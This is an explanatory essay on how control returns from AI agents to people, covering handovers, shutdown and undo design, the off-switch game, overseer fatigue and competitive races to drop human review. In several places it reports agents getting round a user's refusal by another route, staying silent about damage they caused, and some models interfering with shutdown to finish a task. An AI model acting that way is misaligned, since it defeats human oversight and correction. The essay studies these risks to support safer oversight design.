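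The harness, not the agent, should provide the statement of effect. In 68% of the damage reports that recorded how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so its own account may omit what the user needs to know. A harness that runs the command on held-back files, as YoloFS does, can report the changes it observed. If the agent alters the action after the user has approved it, the harness should check it again. Even then, the report can be incomplete. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of the violations, and a user who trusts a clear statement of effect may look less carefully for the rest.

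The options for refusing an action need as much care as the options for approving it. After one practitioner refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether this respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out every way of reaching the same result. For example, a user could forbid anything that needs their password, instead of only forbidding the agent to open the password file, which would still let it look for the password elsewhere.

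## How control returns to a human

An approval gate returns one decision to a person and then lets the agent continue. Sometimes a person has to take back more, such as the rest of the task or control of the whole system. Suppose an online shop has an agent move 10,000 customer accounts to a new system in 20 batches of 500. After each batch, the agent emails those customers a link to set a new password. An employee may have to step in at any point.

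### Four ways control returns

| Event | What triggers it | What the person needs to know | What happens to actions in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops and asks | A choice it can't settle, a missing permission, or a fixed pause | The question, the options and what each would change | The harness holds the action in question, and unrelated work may continue |
| A person interrupts | The person sees a mistake or changes their mind | What the agent was doing and what it has already sent | No new actions start, but actions already sent may finish |
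| A person takes over the task | The agent is stuck, or the person no longer trusts it with the work | What is done, not done and uncertain, and why the agent made its choices | The agent loses its write access before the person starts |
| Someone shuts the system down and undoes its effects | Serious harm, an intrusion, or an agent that ignores an interruption | Everything the agent changed, including outside the company | Processes end, credentials stop working, and the reversal begins |

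While moving the accounts, the agent finds 40 customers who have two accounts under one email address, and it asks whether to merge them. The employee needs to know what merging would do, such as keeping both order histories but only one delivery address. The agent can keep moving other accounts while it waits. The harness should treat silence as a refusal, because if the agent merges the accounts after an hour without an answer, nobody has made the decision. As with Claude Code's own stops, asking the employee works only when the agent recognises that it has a question.

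During the 12th batch, the employee notices that the emails contain the wrong link and presses "stop". If the button only adds a message to the text the model reads, the agent may not process it until its next step, and may not follow it. A more reliable button makes the harness block every further tool call. Even then, the mail server continues to deliver the 11th batch, which it has already accepted. Subagents and scheduled jobs may also keep running unless the stop reaches them. After the stop, the employee could correct the link and let the agent continue, or take away its email tool and let it finish moving the accounts.

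If the employee decides to finish the job by hand, they need much more information. The agent has moved 320 of the 500 accounts in the 12th batch. It had sent a request to move the next account but was stopped before it received a reply. If the employee repeats that request, the customer may end up with two accounts, and if they skip it, the customer may have none. A good handover therefore lists uncertain actions separately so that the person can check them. The employee also needs their own access to both systems, and the agent must lose its write access so that the two can't overwrite each other's work.

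To shut the agent down, the shop ends its processes, cancels its credentials and removes its scheduled jobs. The shop reverses the agent's changes only after this, because otherwise the agent may make them again. The design also has to allow for a sudden stop. If the agent deletes each account from the old system before it creates the new one, a shutdown between the two steps leaves a customer with no account. It is safer to keep the old accounts working until someone has checked the whole batch.

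### "Return of control" in Amazon's agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses the phrase "return of control" in a narrower sense. Its Bedrock Agents service gives developers two ways to involve a person before an agent acts. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains both using the example of an employee who asks an agent to book three days off.

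User confirmation is an ordinary approval gate. The employee sees the request and chooses "confirm" or "reject". If they confirm, the agent submits it.

With return of control, the agent prepares an employee's leave request but doesn't submit it. It passes the details to the application, which shows them in a form the employee can edit. The employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, changes the date and submits the form. The application then books the leave and reports the result to the agent.

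The employee can correct the request instead of rejecting it and explaining what was wrong, but a correction can also introduce a mistake. In AWS's example, the agent has checked the request for three days of leave against a balance of five. If the employee changes three to 100, the agent does not check again, so the company's leave system has to catch the error.

Return of control doesn't always involve a person. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes an agent that needs a weather forecast before it can suggest activities in Seattle. The agent sends the application the name of the function, the location and an identification number. The application fetches the forecast and sends it back with the same number, so that the agent can match it to the request and continue. In this example, control passes to the developer's software without a person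 making any decision. AWS lists several things the application may do with a request, including showing it to a user, validating it, changing it or rejecting it. An auditor who wants to know whether people control an agent would therefore have to check what the application does with each request.

Both features let an agent stop and ask a person, but they don't prepare that person to take over a half-finished task, which is much harder.

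### Why taking over is slow

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem of returning control to a human long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where a computer controls a process and an operator steps in if something goes wrong. The designer may automate the process because people are unreliable, but still leaves them the tasks the designer could not automate, including taking over in an emergency, when the operator needs more skill than usual.

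An operator who has only been watching an automated process is likely to have less skill when they take over. They may overshoot a new setting, correct too far and make the process swing around the target, whereas someone who controls it every day can move it smoothly. They also can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own control. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

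Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Asking the operator to watch the system does not solve this. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also make decisions too quickly, and from too much information, for anyone to check them in real time.

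Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. When there is a little more time, operators can gain more by using responses they have practised often on a simulator.

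*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than a new experiment. Researchers have since measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car.

### Takeover times in automated cars

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. One group drove manually. The others used an automated system while they monitored the road, read newspaper articles on a tablet or played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing. The automated car travelled along a motorway at 120 km/h until it met a situation it could not handle, then sounded a warning and displayed red hands on a steering wheel. Each person went through five such situations.

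| Reaction after a highly distracting drive | Time after the warning | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

The first three rows give the times by which 90% of drivers had reacted. Many drivers were therefore probably in control of the car for several seconds before they had checked the traffic behind them or their own speed. Distracted drivers made these checks up to five seconds later than people who had been driving manually. Drivers who had been watching the road while the automation drove were also slower than the manual drivers.

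The conditions were favourable in that the system never missed a problem or gave a false alarm, and each drive lasted only about five minutes. People who had not touched the controls for two hours might react more slowly. On the other hand, nobody in a simulator is in real danger. Kuehn and colleagues regard their times as approximations, but say that simulator times correlate well with times in real cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, found that simulator and real-car times can differ substantially. Both can be true, because drivers who are slower than others in a simulator may also be slower than others on the road, even if everyone's times differ between the two.

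Takeover times also vary widely between drivers. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers in another simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the mean takeover times of different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A system that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little, because a minority take much longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues define takeover as the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which can happen before the driver understands the traffic.

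The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* says that the first approved lane-keeping system requires the driver to take over within 10 seconds of a request. In an experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, that was enough time for most distracted drivers to switch off the automation but not to check the mirror and speedometer. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

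These times can't be used to predict how long someone needs to take over from a software agent. A driver can see most of what matters through the windows, but the shop's employee may need to read two databases, a list of emails and hundreds of logged actions, which could take minutes or hours. The employee is more like Bainbridge's operators, who read their instruments before a shift. The shop can usually pause the agent while the employee reads, whereas a car on a motorway keeps moving. An agent that trades shares or defends against a cyberattack is more like the car, because the situation changes while the person catches up.

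The order of events in a driving handover probably carries over to AI agents. A person can press "take over" long before they understand the work, just as a driver can hold the wheel before checking the mirror. A test of an agent's handover should therefore measure how long people take to make a correct decision, and include the slower times as well as the average.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

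Bainbridge thought that skills fade when people stop using them. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer".

An agent's user is trying to get their own work done while also checking the agent's plan, tools, actions and their possible consequences. The agent produces this material faster than anyone can review it, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and gradually becomes worse at spotting mistakes. A newcomer may never learn the work well enough to judge what the agent produces.

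Mitchell and colleagues think training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval to train models. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may reward the model for producing more of them, which would give the next user even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

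Decades of research on automation support the claim that people lose track of a system they only watch, but the evidence for AI agents is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on early studies and on programmers' accounts of finding the work dull or hard to follow. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that those people would miss a dangerous command. The approval fatigue within a session in Anthropic's experiment doesn't show a lasting loss of skill either. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and measure how many mistakes they catch.

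Some of the proposed remedies would help collect this evidence. An employer could plant known errors ("canaries") in an agent's output and record whether the reviewer finds them. A reviewer who misses one might be given a break, a different task or more training. The employer could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it.

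Other remedies change the reviewer's work. A reviewer could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" The agent could present related changes together, and software could check anything that does not require judgement. Employers could limit the length of sessions, rotate staff and have them regularly do the task without AI. They could choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work, and stop rewarding speed.

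Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies together, and Bainbridge's paper gives reasons to doubt some of them. Operators who copied numbers without noticing them might also answer a reflective question without thinking once they have seen it many times. Bainbridge also warned against artificially increasing the number of computer failures to keep operators alert, because this would make operators stop trusting the system. Canaries may avoid this problem if the employer tells reviewers afterwards which errors were planted. Breaks and rotation seem safer because they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

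One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions within a longer plan. The distinction is fair, but people may still be able to adapt. Programmers, for example, may learn which changes need attention, especially with better tools. Adapting is harder when an agent rarely fails, because its overseer gets almost no practice with failures.

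### The off-switch game

Even if a person is ready to take control, an agent might have a reason to prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot whose goal is to help a person would let that person switch it off.

The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person knows *U* and judges perfectly, they allow the action only when *U* is at least 0.

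Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits for a perfect judge, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Nobody has to program it to accept shutdown, because the person's choice gives it information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

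Now suppose the judge makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*), and a bad one with probability 0.4 × *e*. Waiting is then worth

10 × 0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 10 × 0.4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4.

| Judge's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
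| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

Real judges may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Anthropic's testers let through about 86% of dangerous commands. If the judge in this example let through the same share of bad actions but blocked only 3% of good ones, waiting would be worth 6 × 0.97 − 4 × 0.864, or about 2.4, which is only slightly better than acting alone.

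The judge also has to be more accurate as the robot becomes more reliable. If the action is good with probability *p* (at least one half), and good and bad outcomes are equally large, waiting is better only if the judge's error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*. If the robot is right 99% of the time, the judge must be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the rare bad action did 500 units of harm instead of 10, waiting would be better with an error rate of up to about 34%. This is another reason to save approval requests for the few actions that could do great harm.

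### Objections to the game's assumptions

The robot in the game is designed to do whatever is good for the person and is uncertain about what that is. Developers would have to build an agent with those properties, and the theorem does not show how. Language models learn from text and from feedback on their answers, and nobody has shown that this training makes them weigh human preferences in this way.

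The robot can also become certain of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it will then defer only to a person whose judgment is perfect. Critics call a related difficulty the "problem of fully updated deference", in which an agent that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to let them correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

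*The Off-Switch Game* is also optimistic about human error. It gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But its mathematical model assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed commands that were clearly dangerous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and describes the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. It finds that the choice depends on only five statistics, but someone would still need to estimate them for a real person and agent.

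The person in the game also knows whether the action is good. In practice, the agent may have read files that the person hasn't, so it could expect the person to stop a useful action for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players do not see everything. The employee who takes over the account transfer doesn't see everything either, so developers have another reason to show people what the agent knows.

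Finally, the game has one round and no penalty for waiting. If the delay reduces the payoff by *c*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* − *c*. When the error rate *e* is 0.2, waiting stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds 2.

Making an agent very uncertain doesn't fully solve the problem of returning control to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is more willing to wait for a human's decision but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

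In tests, models have usually complied with shutdown, but some have interfered with it to finish a task. A developer should therefore put the off switch where the agent cannot reach it, for example in the system that runs the harness.

### Undoing what the agent did

Switching off an agent does not undo its past actions. People can restore a changed file if they have a copy of the earlier version, but they can't take back a message that someone has read.

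The online shop can put the moved accounts back in the old system. It can also send a second email to the 5,500 customers who received the wrong link, though some of them will have clicked on it already. If the link opened another customer's account, the shop can't make the information in that account private again.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy good work. Suppose the shop has a copy of its database from 9 a.m. and stops the agent at noon. Restoring the whole copy would erase the 70 orders customers placed in between. To reverse only the agent's work, the shop needs a record of the old and new versions of every value the agent changed. The software can then restore a customer's old address if nobody has changed it since the agent did. Otherwise, a person has to decide which address is right.

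This works only if the shop prepares for it. The agent must not be able to delete the copies or edit the record. The record should also group actions that belong together, such as creating a new account and closing the old one, so that nobody reverses only some of them. Someone should try restoring the data before the agent starts, because an untested copy may be incomplete. With write staging, the emails could have waited in a queue for an hour, and the employee could have deleted most of them before they were sent.

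### Organisations that depend on an agent

A company may be able to stop an agent and restore its files, but no longer be able to do the work without it. Suppose 20 clerks each process 50 invoices a day. The company brings in an agent, keeps four clerks to supervise it, and grows from 1,000 invoices a day to 3,000. If it then switches the agent off, the four clerks can process 200 a day at their old speed, so the backlog grows by 2,800 every working day. They will probably be slower than before, because they have had little practice.

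Bainbridge noticed that the skills of operators who had once run plants by hand kept the first automated plants safe. Later operators would not have that experience. The most reliable systems might then need the most spending on training, because their operators would almost never have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about companies where nobody still understands the work well enough to oversee an AI agent.

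Dependence on an agent can also give a manager good reason not to switch it off. In the off-switch game, switching the agent off is worth 0. If the company depends on the agent so much that switching it off is instead worth −15, a perfectly rational manager would let it take an action worth −10. The agent would keep running without having to resist shutdown.

A company can reduce this problem by keeping some ability to work without the agent. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues also want staff to do their tasks regularly without AI. The invoice company could not keep enough clerks for 3,000 invoices a day, but it could decide which 150 are the most urgent and make sure four people can pay those by hand. It could then switch the agent off for a day every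 few months to see whether they manage. The company might find that only the agent's account can open the supplier list, or that nobody remembers how to correct a rejected payment. Each drill would also delay a day's invoices.

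## Why rivals grant more autonomy than they would choose alone

It takes time to approve agents' actions, monitor the agents and practise working without them. A company that drops these precautions can act sooner and more cheaply than a rival that keeps them.

The faster agents get, the more output a company gives up by keeping the same human review. Suppose an agent works on a job for 20 hours, then sits idle for an hour while a person reviews the result. Without the review, it would get through about 5% more work. If a better model does the same job in one hour, dropping the review doubles its output.

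If an agent can start another job while it waits for review, review delays each result but doesn't reduce the number of results. The delay still matters to a share trader, who may miss a price, or to a company under cyberattack, but it hardly matters to a software company whose customers install updates once a month or a drug company whose trial takes two years. Removing review would save the software and drug companies a reviewer's wages, but they would gain almost no speed over a rival.

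### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B sell competing products, and each decides whether to keep human review of its agents. A company that removes review takes business worth *b* from its rival but expects its accidents to cost it *k*. Those accidents also cost the rival *x*, perhaps because customers start to distrust both products.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | With *b* = 3, *k* = 1, *x* = 2 |
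|---|---|---|---|
| Keep review | Keep review | 0 | 0 |
| Remove review | Keep review | *b* − *k* | 2 |
| Keep review | Remove review | −*b* − *x* | −5 |
| Remove review | Remove review | −*k* − *x* | −3 |

If B keeps review, A gets 2 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. If B removes review, A gets −3 by removing its own and −5 by keeping it. Either way, removing review improves A's result by *b* − *k*, which is 2 here. Removal is the better choice whatever B does (it "dominates") exactly when *b* exceeds *k*. B faces the same choice, so both remove review. Each company then takes as much business as it loses, so *b* cancels out and each ends up with −3, although both could have had 0 by keeping review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

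The harm to the rival, *x*, doesn't affect either company's decision. If *x* rose from 2 to 200, both would still remove review and be far worse off. A company with no rival would have no one to take business from, so it would keep review to avoid *k*.

The game leaves out any new value that faster agents create. If working without review also brought each company extra value *g*, each would get *g* − *k* − *x* when both removed review, which is a gain when *g* is more than 3. So dropping some reviews would leave both companies better off.

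Not all haste comes from rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into a contest part, which corresponds to *b*; the risk a developer imposes on others, which corresponds to *x*; and discounting, which means valuing early profits above later ones. An impatient company might hurry even without competitors.

### When restraint depends on confidence

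In the first game, a company gains as much by being the only one to remove review as it loses by being the only one to keep it. These amounts can differ. Suppose two states run air defences and neither plans to attack. Neither gains by responding faster than the other, but a state that responds more slowly could lose 3. With *k* = 1 and *x* = 2 as before, a state that removes review alone gets −1 and its rival gets −5. If both remove it, each gets −3.

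A state does better to keep review if its rival keeps it (0 instead of −1), and to remove review if its rival removes it (−3 instead of −5). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. The outcome is stable if both states keep review or if both remove it.

Which outcome they reach depends on what each company expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps review. Keeping review is worth −5(1 − *p*), and removing it is worth −*p* − 3(1 − *p*), so keeping it is better when *p* is above two thirds. If *k* rose from 1 to 2, that threshold would fall to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company removes review whatever it expects the rival to do, and would still do so after the same rise in *k*.

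A single motive can determine whether a real situation is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, includes a defence minister who must decide whether to limit drones that can kill without human confirmation. The case is a prisoner's dilemma because the minister would most like to build the drones while the rival holds back, which would bring deterrence and prestige. If the minister only feared being weaker than the rival, it would be an assurance game. Of two models given the case, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the drones.

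The heads of two AI companies have described their position as something like an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers are weak evidence of an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain from saying such things if its rivals believed it and held back.

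### *Racing to the Precipice*

Companies can also weaken their precautions gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

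A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so it matters less when capabilities vary widely.

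The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth *se*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

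*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

For a small cut in safety, the left side of the first equation corresponds to *b* in the two-company game and the right side to *k*. If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same *µ* and *e*, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams' enmity, *e*, falls to 0.5, the risk disappears.

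Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

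More teams and greater enmity between them usually increase the risk. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be highly capable, and capable teams take fewer shortcuts.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, and two strong teams that know they are level take almost none. Public knowledge of capability is safer than private knowledge only when skill and enmity both matter little, as in the last row.

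The number of competitors could be large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Few of these projects can have had a realistic chance of finishing first, so the number of serious competitors is lower than 72. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds, because none can avoid the loss by stopping alone. Rivals that all remove review face the same problem on a smaller scale.

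### Whether rivals should know how far ahead they are

The case for secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with an element of luck. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

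1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50.

When luck matters, cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even closely matched rivals keep more of their precautions. States also compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public and private knowledge are equally risky when *m* is about 6. They find that states are safest when none knows even its own capability, but a government or company can hardly arrange that.

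They use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can cause danger. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without demonstrating it. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, openness spurred competition instead. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, which showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they hurried to catch up. These cases fit the model, but nobody has measured *m* for either race, so they don't test where secrecy becomes safer than openness.

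### Races between states

A government may care more about its strength relative to a rival than about profit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each state a security payoff equal to its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Under this payoff, a state that slows down to improve safety loses security whenever its rival continues, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the payoff has no term for accidents, which is equivalent to setting *k* to zero in the two-player game and makes racing the better choice by assumption.

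The risk of a disaster that would ruin both states can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose removing review still takes 3 from the rival, but once either state removes it, there is a 5% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100. A second removal adds nothing to the risk. The first state to remove review gets 3 − 5 = −2, so it would rather keep review if its rival does. But if the rival has already removed review, keeping it gives −3 − 5 = −8 and removing it gives −5, so the state would remove review too.

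Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work this out for two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on a measure of this risk, the effective hazard:

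- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer the safe pace. If the leader slows down for a while and its rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits. It earns 0.3448 by racing at once, and that 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

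In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when two states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They assume that pausing is safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary the harm from losing control, the gap between the states, the value of winning and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system. In the model, both states pause if the harm is great enough, and both race if it is small, especially when they are nearly level. Two other outcomes are possible in between. One is an assurance game ("Trust"), in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does too. In the other ("Subversion"), the leader pauses but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

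They argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, such as a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But the model depends on how much harm governments expect from losing control, and polls are only indirect evidence of that. The model also assumes that pausing removes all risk, which makes a pause look better than it would be if one side could cheat.

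### Accidents that hurt their owner

If an unreliable agent mostly harms the company that runs it, the company has its own reason to keep review. This raises *k*, and if *k* exceeds *b*, the prisoner's dilemma disappears. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the developers who skip safety bear the risk. The coding agents that deleted files also hurt their own users first. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on another company, and *x* represents that harm.

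A company also has to recognise *k* for it to have any effect. The company sees every day how much time review takes, but a rare accident may not happen for years, so it can easily underestimate the risk. People disagree even more about the risk of catastrophe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a forum post, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. A higher estimate of that probability raises *k* for anyone who expects the disaster to harm them too.

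Liability would move some of *x* into *k*. If a court made A pay for all the damage its accidents caused B, removing review would cost A *k* + *x* = 3, the same as *b*, so A would gain nothing. But if *b* were 4, A would still remove review, because courts don't normally make a company compensate a rival for customers it won by working faster. Liability also deters states less than companies, because states can often refuse to pay.

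### Safety that saves time

The race models assume that precautions slow a developer down, but some precautions make agents more useful. For example, a company can let an agent work longer if a file system can undo the agent's mistakes. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, argues that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all.

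This objection changes *b*, because a company gains nothing on its rival by dropping a precaution that takes no time. But safety tools can also lower *k* for a company that removes its human reviewers. Suppose removing them wins business worth 3, and a good classifier cuts the expected cost of accidents without review from 4 to 1. The company kept its reviewers before it had the classifier, because the accidents would have cost more than the business was worth, but now it removes them. Accidents may become rarer while people make fewer of the decisions, which is fine for routine coding but not where a person's judgement matters for its own sake.

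### Leaders with time to spare

A company a year ahead of its rivals has time for an hour of review. Its lead reduces *b*, because a rival can't take much business from it by working slightly faster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when *e* is 1, but takes full precautions, a safety level of 1, when *e* is 0.3.

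The laggard may also hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. The leader could also offer to share other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous one, as in *The IAEA Solution*.

A lead therefore lowers *b* for both sides, but only if it is secure. In Roussel's Subversion case, a leader that pauses gives the laggard an opportunity. Trying to build a secure lead may also start the race it is meant to prevent, because the other side sees only a rival speeding up.

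### How talk of a race can start one

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* warns that even the perception of an arms race is likely to speed up risky development. In the assurance game, this changes *p*, the probability that the rival keeps review. If talk of a race lowers *p* from 80% to 60%, *p* falls below the required two thirds and both sides remove review, even though the technology and payoffs have not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race matters only if it changes the players' estimates of *b* or *k*.

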